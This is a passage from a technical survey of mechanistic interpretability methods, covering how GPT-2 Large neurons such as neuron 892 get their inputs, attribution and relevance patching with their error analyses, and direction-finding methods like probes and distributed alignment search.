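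Neuron 892 is in layer 31 of 36, so a boosting role goes against this trend. But it describes typical neurons, and the 12 models all have gated MLPs, which GPT-2 lacks. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that a neuron can look like an enrichment neuron when it responds to one idea and promotes a related one, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin". Neuron 892's input weights align less closely with " an" than its output weights do, so it may partly respond to something else that makes "an" likely, such as an upcoming word that starts with a vowel.

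The best evidence of where such a signal originates comes from Qwen-3, a newer family of models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an accountant". They traced features learned by training a substitute for each MLP layer, rather than neurons. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. These fed into features that promote the word "accountant", which activated features that promote "an".

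To test this, Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero on prompts where the model had chosen the right article. The probability of the right article fell when it was "an", but barely changed when it was "a". On prompts where a model had failed, they multiplied those features by five, which made "an" much more likely where it was correct. When they held all the other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. So the noun mostly influences the article through features that lie between the noun features and the output.

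Neuron 892 could be one of the intermediate steps in GPT-2 Large, though nobody has shown that it is. The apple prompt is also easier in one respect, because the noun is already in the text and the model only has to find it. The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". Miller and Neo had similar difficulty getting GPT-2 to predict " an", so perhaps models of this size only predict it when the prompt contains the noun.

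### Attention heads that activate next-token neurons

Clement Neo studied neuron inputs again, with Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez, in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (EMNLP conference, November 2024). They studied many neurons in GPT-2 Large instead of one, but considered only the inputs from attention heads.

For each neuron, they calculated its highest congruence with any token. They then took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers, where most tokens have their most congruent neuron. These 200 neurons were their next-token neurons.

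They ran 10,000 texts from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. Many of these were long, so they cut words from the beginning as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. For example, they cut a news article about a baseball team to "while baseball stadiums can come and", which still activated the "go" neuron. They discarded any text that still had more than 100 tokens.

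For each remaining text, they gave every head up to the neuron's layer a head attribution score:

head attribution score = head's output · neuron's input weights

This is the head's part of the sum in brackets. The score leaves out σ, which doesn't affect the ranking because σ is the same for every head at a given position. A head counted as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's. A neuron in layer 31 has 640 heads before it, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 15 heads would count as active on any text. An active head therefore contributes much more than most other heads, but the neuron may not depend on it.

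Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts, so different heads could lead the same neuron to predict the same word. One head activated the "as" neuron in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". One head activated the "number" neuron for rankings, as in "number one", and another activated it for identification numbers, as in "passport number". In GPT-2 Medium, a head activated a "but" neuron after "no choice".

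To find such cases automatically, Neo, Cohen and Barez selected heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's top texts. They gave GPT-4 the texts where each head was active and those where it wasn't, and asked it to explain the difference. For the "as" head, GPT-4's explanation was that the head responds to phrases about an approximate time, a possible range, or a comparison with some speed or level. This selection leaves out any head that activates the neuron on every text, which could be the neuron's most important input.

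They then tested the explanations. GPT-4 saw only the explanation and had to say whether the head would be active on each of ten new texts. The explanation's score is the average of two shares: how many of GPT-4's "active" answers were right, and how many of its "inactive" answers were. (The paper calls these the true positive and true negative rates, but its formula divides by the number of answers of each kind.)

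Random guessing would give a score of about 0.5. The mean for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, so the typical explanation was only slightly better than guessing. The mean was slightly lower when GPT-4 received 10 texts (0.571) or 30 texts (0.565) instead of 20. If GPT-4 gave the same answer for every text, the score was the share it got right, so always answering "active" would score 0.7 for a head that was active on seven of the ten texts. Some high scores may therefore not reflect good explanations.

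However, some low scores may come from GPT-4's failures rather than from the heads. Some heads were active only when the text repeated an earlier phrase and the neuron's token was about to complete it. GPT-4 missed this well-known attention head pattern. Its explanations were too broad or relied on the active texts being longer, which was often a result of the cutting.

As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons from each of the same five layers. Scores for the next-token neurons leaned towards the high end (a skew of −0.13), while scores for the random neurons leaned towards the low end (+0.23). This suggests that it is easier to describe what activates a next-token neuron than a random one. But skew measures a distribution's shape, not its average, so it doesn't show how much better the explanations were.

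The examples are more convincing than the average score, and they show that some heads activate a neuron in contexts people can recognise. The scores suggest that such heads are a minority, or at least that GPT-4 could describe only a minority of the heads.

### Testing the connection

A high attribution score shows that a head's output lines up with a neuron's input weights, but the model's prediction may not depend on that connection. To test whether it does, Neo, Cohen and Barez zeroed one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the neuron's token fell. The probability fell more on texts where the head was active than on other texts, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³ for GPT-2 Large.

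But the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. A tiny p-value means that the two groups of texts almost certainly differ, but it doesn't measure by how much. The p-values were less extreme for GPT-2 Medium (4 × 10⁻¹³) and Small (1 × 10⁻⁵), but the researchers also studied fewer neurons in those models: 80 in Medium and 60 in Small, compared with 200 in Large. More data makes a difference of the same size look more certain, so the p-values don't show that the effect is larger in larger models.

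They suggest that other heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads may take over when one is missing, the compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured. Another possible reason is that the model was already nearly certain of the token, since the texts were the ones that activated the neuron most. If the probability is 95%, lowering the token's logit by 1 only reduces it to about 87%. Measuring logits would avoid this problem.

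The small effect implies that a head is probably one of several inputs that together raise a next-token neuron's activation, and that a single head rarely switches the neuron on by itself.

Even a large effect wouldn't have shown that the head acts through the neuron, because zeroing a head removes its output from everything later in the model. This matters especially for neurons like 892, whose input weights align with the embedding of the token they promote. A head whose output aligns with those weights probably also aligns with the token's embedding, so it would raise the token's logit directly, even without the neuron.

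One can test the edge from the head to the neuron by subtracting the head's output from the neuron's input only and recomputing the neuron's activation. Everything else still receives the head's output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls this path ablation and uses it in the other direction, from a neuron to the attention head it switches off. The same test would measure how much of a head's effect on "as" goes through the "as" neuron.

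### How many inputs a neuron needs

Knittel and Pfister consider earlier neurons as well as attention as inputs to every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ask whether a small share of the terms in the sum is enough to determine a neuron's activation. They split attention into components smaller than heads, counting separately each of the 1,280 numbers that an attention layer of GPT-2 Large copies.

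They score each component by how much its term varies across ordinary text:

relevance of component s to neuron i = (u′ᵢ · vₛ)² × Var(cₛ / σ)

The score uses variance because a constant contribution can't explain why a neuron is active in one place and not in another. A component that always adds 5 to the neuron's input acts as part of the neuron's bias, so its relevance is zero. Each component's variance only needs to be measured once, and the dot products come from the weights, so the method works for all neurons without a specific prompt or task.

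The ranking for a given neuron is tested by keeping the highest-scoring components and the embeddings, and replacing every other component's activation with its average. The neuron's input is then recalculated on new text and compared with its real input.

One of their measures is how well the recalculated input still separates positions where the neuron is active (activation above 0.5) from those where it isn't. They report this as AUROC, the probability that a random active position gets a higher value than a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only 5% of components kept, most layers still had an AUROC above 0.9. Random selection did much worse, reaching only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layer of each model even with 25% of components kept.

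This is good evidence that a neuron's inputs are far from evenly spread. But 5% of a very large number is still large. For a neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, such as neuron 892, the count is:

| Source | Components |
|---|---|
| 31 earlier MLP layers × 5,120 neurons | 158,720 |
| 32 attention layers × 1,280 numbers | 40,960 |
| Total | 199,680 |
| 5% of the total | 9,984 |

About 10,000 inputs are far too many for a person to go through or to call a circuit. Knittel and Pfister point out that most of them are inactive on any given text. If one in twenty were active, about 500 would remain. To check this reasoning, they kept only the strongest 15% or 5% of activations in each earlier layer, and the AUROC hardly changed. The figure of 500 is probably too low, because high-variance components are likely to be active more often than average. They also describe their percentages as upper bounds,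 because a better way of choosing inputs might need fewer.

An AUROC of 0.9 is also less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 of 10,000 positions. A test that flags 90 of these and 990 of the other 9,900 can have an AUROC of 0.9 even though 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. Knittel and Pfister also take σ from the unmodified run, so the components they replace still affect the neuron through σ.

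In GPT-2 Large, ranking the inputs of middle-layer neurons by dot product alone worked almost as well as using the full score, while ranking them by variance alone was much worse. So one can get a reasonable list of a neuron's likely inputs just by multiplying weights, much as Miller and Neo did for its outputs. The most relevant components were usually in the layers just before the neuron. This may help explain why no single layer stood out for neuron 892, although that finding was about the size of each layer's contribution, not its variance.

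Testing each neuron separately could hide small errors that build up. Knittel and Pfister therefore restricted the inputs of all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors in early layers carried through to later ones, and measured the model's perplexity. Moderate restrictions barely changed it. In GPT-2 Large, perplexity began to rise faster when only about 15% of inputs were kept. Around the same point, choosing inputs separately for each neuron started to lose its advantage over keeping the same high-variance components for all of them. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, both changes happened between 10% and 5%.

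For a neuron in layer 31, 15% is about 30,000 inputs. Each neuron has its own list of inputs, and almost any component may be on some neuron's list, so the result doesn't mean that 15% of the model is enough.

The ranking also favours inputs that matter often, which is a weakness when studying a specific behaviour. A component that adds 10 to a neuron's input at one position in 10,000, and nothing elsewhere, has a variance of about 0.01. Another component whose contribution typically fluctuates by 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so it ranks far higher, even though the first contributes much more when it is active. A head that activates the "as" neuron only in phrases like "as early as" could therefore drop out of the list. To explain one prediction, it makes more sense to rank the terms on that prompt, as Neo, Cohen and Barez did for heads.

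### Tracing first-layer neurons back to words

The sum is much shorter at the start of the model. A neuron in layer 0 receives input only from the embeddings and one attention layer. Knittel and Pfister found that even 1% of the attention components was nearly enough to preserve the activations of these neurons, which seem to depend mostly on the embeddings.

Attention still matters for some neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) traced the inputs of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small back to the words in the text. This is hard because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. The model gives every earlier position a raw score and divides it by the total, so the weight on any word depends on all the others.

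Gibson found six heads in the first layer that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what the words are. Each head's total averages over many words, so it changes fairly little from text to text. Gibson measured these totals on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants. Under this approximation, each word adds its own fixed amount to a neuron's input, with less weight on words further back. One can then calculate that amount for every token in the vocabulary from the model's weights.

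For neuron 704, the tokens that add most include "favour", "colour", "London" and "BBC", while those that subtract most include "favor", "color", "Texas" and "GOP". The neuron responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. It wasn't active on the calibration text, so Gibson found its role without first finding any text that activated it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

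Gibson compared the estimates with the six heads' real contributions on 1,000 texts and found a median correlation of 0.95. The estimates were less accurate for texts with an unusual share of very common words such as "the". For example, for a neuron that responds to religious text, they were consistently too low on the Bible. The comparison also fixes the current word as "the" and covers only these heads' contributions, not the neuron's whole activation.

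This works because the heads in the first layer receive only embeddings. By layer 26, where attention seems to bring in "apple", the residual stream at that word's position also contains the output of 26 attention layers and 26 MLPs. How much "apple" adds to neuron 892's input therefore depends on the rest of the text, not only on the weights.

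## Estimating every neuron's effect with gradients

Before tracing a neuron's inputs, someone has to find a neuron worth tracing. Patching can find one, but it takes a separate run of the model for every candidate. Miller and Neo patched 5,120 neurons at one position of one prompt. Patching all 184,320 neurons of GPT-2 Large at one position would take 184,320 forward passes, and patching them at every position of 100 ten-token prompts would take 184 million. For a single 1,024-token prompt in the much larger Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

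In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate all of these effects at once. The estimates take little compute but can be badly wrong, and much of the later work is about when this happens.

### A straight-line approximation

Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one neuron's activation a, with everything after the neuron recomputed. Patching changes the activation by δ, the difference between its values on the two prompts. Attribution patching replaces the true effect with a first-order approximation:

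true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = δ × M′(a)

The gradient M′(a) is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation starts to change. For the apple and lemon prompts, one would run the model on both and save the activations, then run a backward pass from the logit difference on the lemon prompt. The backward pass, which is also used to train neural networks, gives the gradient for every neuron at every position. Multiplying each gradient by the neuron's δ gives the estimated effect, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all neurons in the model.

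For a neuron in the last layer, the gradient is almost the same as the neuron's direct contribution per unit of activation. For an earlier neuron, the gradient also includes the effects that pass through later layers.

The approximation is good when M is close to a straight line between a and a + δ, but it can fail when M curves. Suppose the patched neuron affects the output only through one later neuron, whose activation adds directly to the logit difference. If the patch raises the later neuron's input from −3 to 2, GELU raises its activation by about 1.96, which is the true effect. But GELU is nearly flat at −3, with a slope of about −0.012, so the estimate is 5 × −0.012 = −0.06, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

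Patching in the opposite direction produces the opposite error. GELU's slope at 2 is about 1.09, so the estimate for going from 2 to −3 is −5.43, but the true effect is −1.96. A list of neurons ranked by estimated effect can therefore include unimportant neurons near the top and miss important ones. The unimportant ones are easy to catch by patching the neurons at the top of the list, but the missed ones are much harder to find.

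Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate can also miss a neuron when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron directly adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but later layers respond by subtracting 0.9. The true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the later layers' response by just 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce such cancellations, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In Pythia-12B, this recovered the most important neurons that the ordinary estimate had ranked too low. It needs 36 backward passes in GPT-2 Large. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because the cancellations tend to depend on the particular prompt.

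Kramár and colleagues tested single neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, rather than in GPT-2, and some of their prompts called for "a" or "an". Attribution patching found the most important neurons with less computation than any alternative that didn't build on it.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient at one point misses whatever happens further along the path. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of gradient-based estimates when the function is locally flat. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, instead averages the gradient over several points between the two activations:

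estimate = δ × average of M′ between a and a + δ

In the GELU example, we can divide the path from −3 to 2 into five equal parts and take the slope in the middle of each. The slopes are about −0.04, −0.13, 0.13, 0.87 and 1.13. Their average is 0.39, and multiplying it by the path's length of 5 gives 1.96, which matches the true effect. For any smooth function, the estimate approaches the true effect as more points are used.

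This version of integrated gradients is hard to justify for single neurons because each neuron needs its own path. With ten points per path, each neuron takes ten forward and ten backward passes, whereas patching it takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B. Integrating along eight points for just 256 neurons took about 147 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

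The version that needs less compute moves all the activations together from one prompt's values to the other's, so ten steps cover every neuron in the model. But it doesn't estimate what patching one neuron would do. If two neurons are backups for each other, patching either one into the lemon run can restore the whole boost to " an", whereas when both move together, integrated gradients splits the credit between them, which may be a reasonable way to share it.

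### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the two forward passes and one backward pass of attribution patching but change the rules of the backward pass. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies δ by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. In practice, this means splitting each nonlinear operation into a factor and something the factor multiplies, then treating the factor as a constant:

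- LayerNorm divides the stream by its standard deviation, σ. The backward pass holds σ at its value on the original prompt.
- GELU multiplies its input z by the normal probability Φ(z), which the backward pass holds constant.
- An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. The backward pass can hold the weights constant, so that only the vectors vary.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule as an option but didn't use it on GPT-2 or any other model they tested. For GPT-2, they used the LayerNorm and GELU rules, with ordinary gradients through attention.

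A small example shows why holding LayerNorm's divisor constant can help so much. It leaves out the subtraction of the mean and uses a residual stream of two numbers, (10, 0), both produced by one MLP. The score is the first number divided by the vector's length, so it starts at 10/10 = 1. Patching the MLP's output to (0, 10) lowers the score to 0.

The ordinary gradient misses this completely. Increasing the first number lengthens the vector in proportion, so the score doesn't change, and a tiny change to the second number has almost no effect. Both gradients are 0, so the estimate is also 0. If the length is held at 10, the score is the first number divided by 10, and the estimate is −1, which is correct.

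The GELU rule helps less. In the example with inputs of −3 and 2, its estimates are about 0.01 and −4.89, still far from the true effects of 1.96 and −1.96. But Φ(z) always lies between 0 and 1, whereas GELU's slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. An estimate for an early neuron multiplies many such factors, so removing negative factors and factors above 1 makes the estimate steadier.

Holding these factors constant also hides any effect a neuron has by changing them. Entropy neurons act mainly through the final LayerNorm's σ, so relevance patching would miss most of their effect. Adding the attention rule would also hide the effect of a neuron that switches off a head by changing where the head attends, as neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium seems to do.

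### The result for GPT-2 Large

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. In these prompts, as in Li and Janson's sentence about Mary and John, the model has to predict the name of the person who receives an object. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement up to scale.

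| GPT-2 model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, relevance patching | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |

For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was essentially useless, while relevance patching gave estimates close to the true effects. Relevance patching had a much smaller advantage in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where its correlation for MLP outputs was 0.622, compared with 0.471 for attribution patching.

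In this test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched whole MLP outputs and summed the estimates over the coordinates of each output, so the 5,120 neurons of a layer shared one score. The correlations of 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching therefore don't show how well either method ranks the neurons within a layer.

Attribution patching should do better on single neurons than on whole MLP outputs, because its linear approximation is more accurate for small changes. Replacing a whole MLP output can change the residual stream a lot, as in the example with two numbers, while replacing one neuron's contribution usually changes it very little. Nanda suspected early on that the method would do worse on whole layers than on small components.

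A few extreme errors can also greatly lower a correlation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found attribution patching less reliable in some places, including the MLP of layer 0. If the estimate for that MLP is very wrong, the correlation could be near zero even if the estimates for most other layers are reasonable.

### Measuring the errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct attribution patching by adding the next term of the approximation:

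estimate = δ × M′(a) + ½ × δ² × M″(a)

M″(a), the second derivative, measures how quickly the gradient changes. Computing it takes one extra backward pass through the gradient calculation. The paper's reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A score of 0.1 suggests an error of about 10%, while a score near 1 means the original estimate could be wrong in size or even sign.

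They recommend estimating every component's effect, flagging the components that score above a threshold such as 0.3, and correcting only those estimates. On heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

The correction can make the estimate worse when δ is large. In the GELU example, it changes the estimate from −0.06 to −0.45, further from the true effect of 1.96. It also raised the error for the five most important attention heads in Pythia-410M from 22% to 47% on indirect-object prompts. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced that error to 18%. This method gives an estimate of 1.97 in the GELU example.

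Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 results are all for GPT-2 Small. For single neurons in that model, the correction lowered the median error from 32.8% to 12.1%. However, those figures are for estimates based on the neuron's input, before GELU, rather than its activation.

Patching a neuron's input and patching its activation have the same true effect, because both leave the neuron with the same activation. But an estimate that starts from the input has to approximate the neuron's GELU with a straight line, while one that starts from the activation uses the exact change in GELU's output. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% from the input and 6.2% from the activation. The correction lowered the activation error only slightly, to 6.1%, and Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching for activations. Kramár and colleagues also used activations for this reason.

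The comparison is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's main claim, that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than the patched component's own nonlinearity. For neurons in Pythia-2.8B, bypassing that one nonlinearity removed more than four fifths of the error. Part of their evidence is that correcting for GELU's curvature alone made the estimates far worse. But the correction they describe is ½f″(z)δ², where f″ is GELU's second derivative. It leaves out how strongly the neuron's activation affects the logit difference, so its failure is weak evidence of how much of the error GELU causes.

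The most direct evidence on single neurons comes from Zhang, Zheng and Wang, who patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and compared the results with plain attribution patching on three tasks. Added up over a layer, the errors were 1.4% to 1.8% as large as the true effects. This suggests much better accuracy than a correlation of 0.006 does, but Gemma is a newer model with gated neurons, and the tests measure different things.

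They then reduced the errors further by noticing that, on a given prompt, many neurons' estimates are off in the same direction. Their method has two parts:

1. Patch 64 neurons from across the whole range of estimates, and find the median error. Add this to the estimate of every neuron that hasn't been patched.
2. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates, and use the measured effects instead.

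This lowered the error to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Spending the same computing time only on patching the top neurons gave an error of 0.9% to 1.7%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters little for finding only the top neurons. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on neurons in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but they used GPT-2 only for a small illustration.

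### Learning which neurons to keep

All of these methods estimate what happens when one neuron changes. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train a ranking of components so that keeping the top ones preserves the model's behaviour. Training adjusts only one score per component and leaves the model's weights fixed.

Each training step picks a random budget k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Every component then gets a blend of two activations:

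blended activation = weight × own activation + (1 − weight) × activation on the other prompt

If the blended model no longer prefers the original answer, gradient descent adjusts the scores. Because k varies from step to step, the same ranking has to work for circuits of every size, with each smaller circuit contained in the larger ones. The method is closely related to integrated gradients, and its expected scores after one step of ordinary gradient descent are a version of them.

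A learned ranking can account for backup neurons that individual patches miss, because training penalises a ranking that leaves out both a neuron and its backup. But a neuron's score depends on which other neurons the ranking keeps, so it doesn't measure the size of that neuron's effect.

At the time of the paper, the method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and it keeps rising when faithfulness exceeds 1, meaning that a circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference, so a score of 5.6 isn't evidence that the circuits closely match the model. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and also measure whether small circuits still rank the right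 answer above the wrong one. On that measure, integrated gradients did slightly better than this method for some types of component.

They ran the method on GPT-2 Small, but only for attention heads, whole MLPs and the connections between them. Their single-neuron results all come from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Rank first, then patch

Nobody seems to have compared any of these estimates with real patching for single neurons in GPT-2 Large. Results from Pythia and Gemma suggest that plain attribution patching would work fairly well, but checking an estimate would still require patching the neuron itself.

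For one position on one prompt pair, it may not even be necessary to estimate. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-9B, 184,320 patches would take roughly 11 to 27 minutes, and GPT-2 Large is less than a tenth of Gemma's size. Estimates become more useful with many prompts and positions. A sound procedure would then be:

1. Choose many prompt pairs, and estimate every neuron's effect from its activation after GELU. Average the absolute values, so that effects with opposite signs don't cancel out.
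2. Patch neurons one at a time, starting from the top of the list, and replace the estimates with the measured effects. The top 0.1% in GPT-2 Large is only 184 neurons.
3. Check for neurons that the estimates missed by patching random groups of the rest. Kramár and colleagues compare groups that include a given neuron with groups that don't, which gives an upper bound on how large a missed effect is likely to be. This assumes that the neurons' effects roughly add up.
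4. Patch the confirmed neurons again on new prompt pairs.

The recent paper *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used attribution patching to rank neurons on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, then patched each task's top 0.1% by replacing their activations. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same broad kind, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5 points on tasks of different kinds. Because the neurons in each group were replaced together, these patches confirm that the groups matter but not that every neuron in them does. The paper used GPT-2 only as a weak baseline, and it couldn't do the reasoning tasks.

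The apple and lemon prompts would make a good first test of the estimates in GPT-2 Large. Miller and Neo have already patched every neuron in layer 31 at the final position, so one could check whether attribution patching and relevance patching both rank neuron 892 first, and how close each method's estimate comes to the neuron's measured share of 50%.

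## How direction-based methods find their units

The methods described so far all start from the 184,320 neurons that GPT-2 Large already has. A researcher who prefers directions has to find them first. They can do this by training a probe, comparing average activations, searching for a direction that changes the output when swapped, or training a large dictionary of directions with a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. These methods optimise different things, so they can give different directions for the same behaviour.

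### Why many researchers left neurons

The main argument against neurons comes from superposition. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A model's activations can be broken down into features that make sense separately.
2. Each feature has a direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength.
3. The model represents more features than it has dimensions.
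4. The features' directions therefore can't all line up with neurons, so some neurons must respond to several features.
5. Most features are absent most of the time, which makes it possible to recover their directions from the activations.

Elhage and colleagues regard the first two steps as hypotheses with good support. For example, subtracting a model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". They also point out that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a later neuron can pick up a feature in a single step if that feature has a direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) names the assumption of linearity as its main disagreement with them.

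The third step is harder to establish. The toy models showed that small networks can learn superposition and even compute absolute values while using it, and three outside groups replicated some of the basic results. But researchers choose how many features a toy model has and how rare each one is, and nobody knows either number for a language model. Elhage and colleagues list a statistical test for superposition among their open questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still calls superposition a hypothesis.

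The network may also have room for fewer extra features than the geometry allows. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the network must also be able to detect which features are present. Elhage and colleagues use a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Under this bound, the maximum number of features of a given rarity is proportional to the number of dimensions. Ignoring an unknown constant, the formula gives about 22 features per dimension if each is present 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is present 0.1% of the time.

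The fourth step follows from the third, but it doesn't imply that every neuron is polysemantic. Some neurons in the toy models responded to only one feature. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found many polysemantic neurons in early layers, and evidence in the weights that the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Neuron 892 is in layer 31 of 36, well outside the first quarter.

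Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights make some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than features.

The best argument for fitting directions is that it often works. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many learned features are much more monosemantic than neurons, and some have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. These results would be a good reason to use directions even if superposition were only part of the explanation.

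### Probes and differences of means

To train a linear probe for "an", one could collect activations from positions just before an article and label each activation x "an" or "a". Training then finds a vector w and a number b for which the sign of w · x + b best predicts the label.

The difference of means needs the same labels but no training:

d = average activation before "an" − average activation before "a"

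A probe and a difference of means can give different directions for the same property. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two coordinates, but the second coordinate is much noisier. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, while the probe relies mostly on the first because that coordinate separates the classes better. The probe is better for detecting the property, while the difference of means shows how the activations shift on average.

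Neither method tests whether the model uses the direction. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as adding a multiple of the direction to the activations or removing their component along it.

Probes also find only properties that someone has labelled, and each new property needs a new probe. But they can help find neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes, each limited to a few neurons, so a successful probe identifies the neurons that carry the information.

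### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, made the intervention part of the search. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions that change the output in a predicted way when one swaps their values between inputs:

1. Write down a simple causal model of how the network might solve the task, with at least one intermediate variable.
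2. Use it to predict the answer if that variable took its value from a different input.
3. Rotate the network's activations, swap a chosen number of the rotated coordinates between the two inputs, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match the predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

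Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, each 1 (true) or 0 (false), are both true. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true". For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −1.2. For (1, 1), they are about 0.60 and 1.28, so the result is 0.08.

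Suppose we want to replace the first network's first input with the second's. Copying the first hidden value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". If we undo the rotation before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and swapping it gives 0.08, the correct answer. This example slightly favors directions over neurons, though, because the network is linear and its hidden units have no privileged basis.

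A better test used ReLU networks that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS reached 100% accuracy in the best case. A search over groups of neurons reached 60%, where chance is about 50%. But the search only tried neighbouring neurons, and the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Choosing the neurons closest to the learned directions gave 73%, so the search had missed better groups.

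DAS requires someone to supply a causal model and the answers it predicts, which serve as labels. They must also choose how many coordinates to swap, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number.

Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee the right interpretation. In a version of BERT, Geiger and colleagues found directions that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search split these directions almost perfectly into directions for the two words themselves, which showed that the network was storing the pair of words rather than their relation.

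The search can also succeed partly by luck. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, it failed on small ones but did better than chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. With enough dimensions to search, some direction may give the desired output even though the network never learned the task.

### When swapping a direction misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way for this to go wrong. Swapping along a direction v of length 1 changes an activation vector a to

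a + (v · a′ − v · a)v

where a′ is the activation vector from the other input. The swap changes the output if v · a differs between the inputs and if moving along v affects the output. But these two properties can come from different parts of v.

They show this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

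Suppose x is 1, and we swap in the value from a run where x is 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run where x is 5, even though the swap didn't change the third unit, which normally determines the output.

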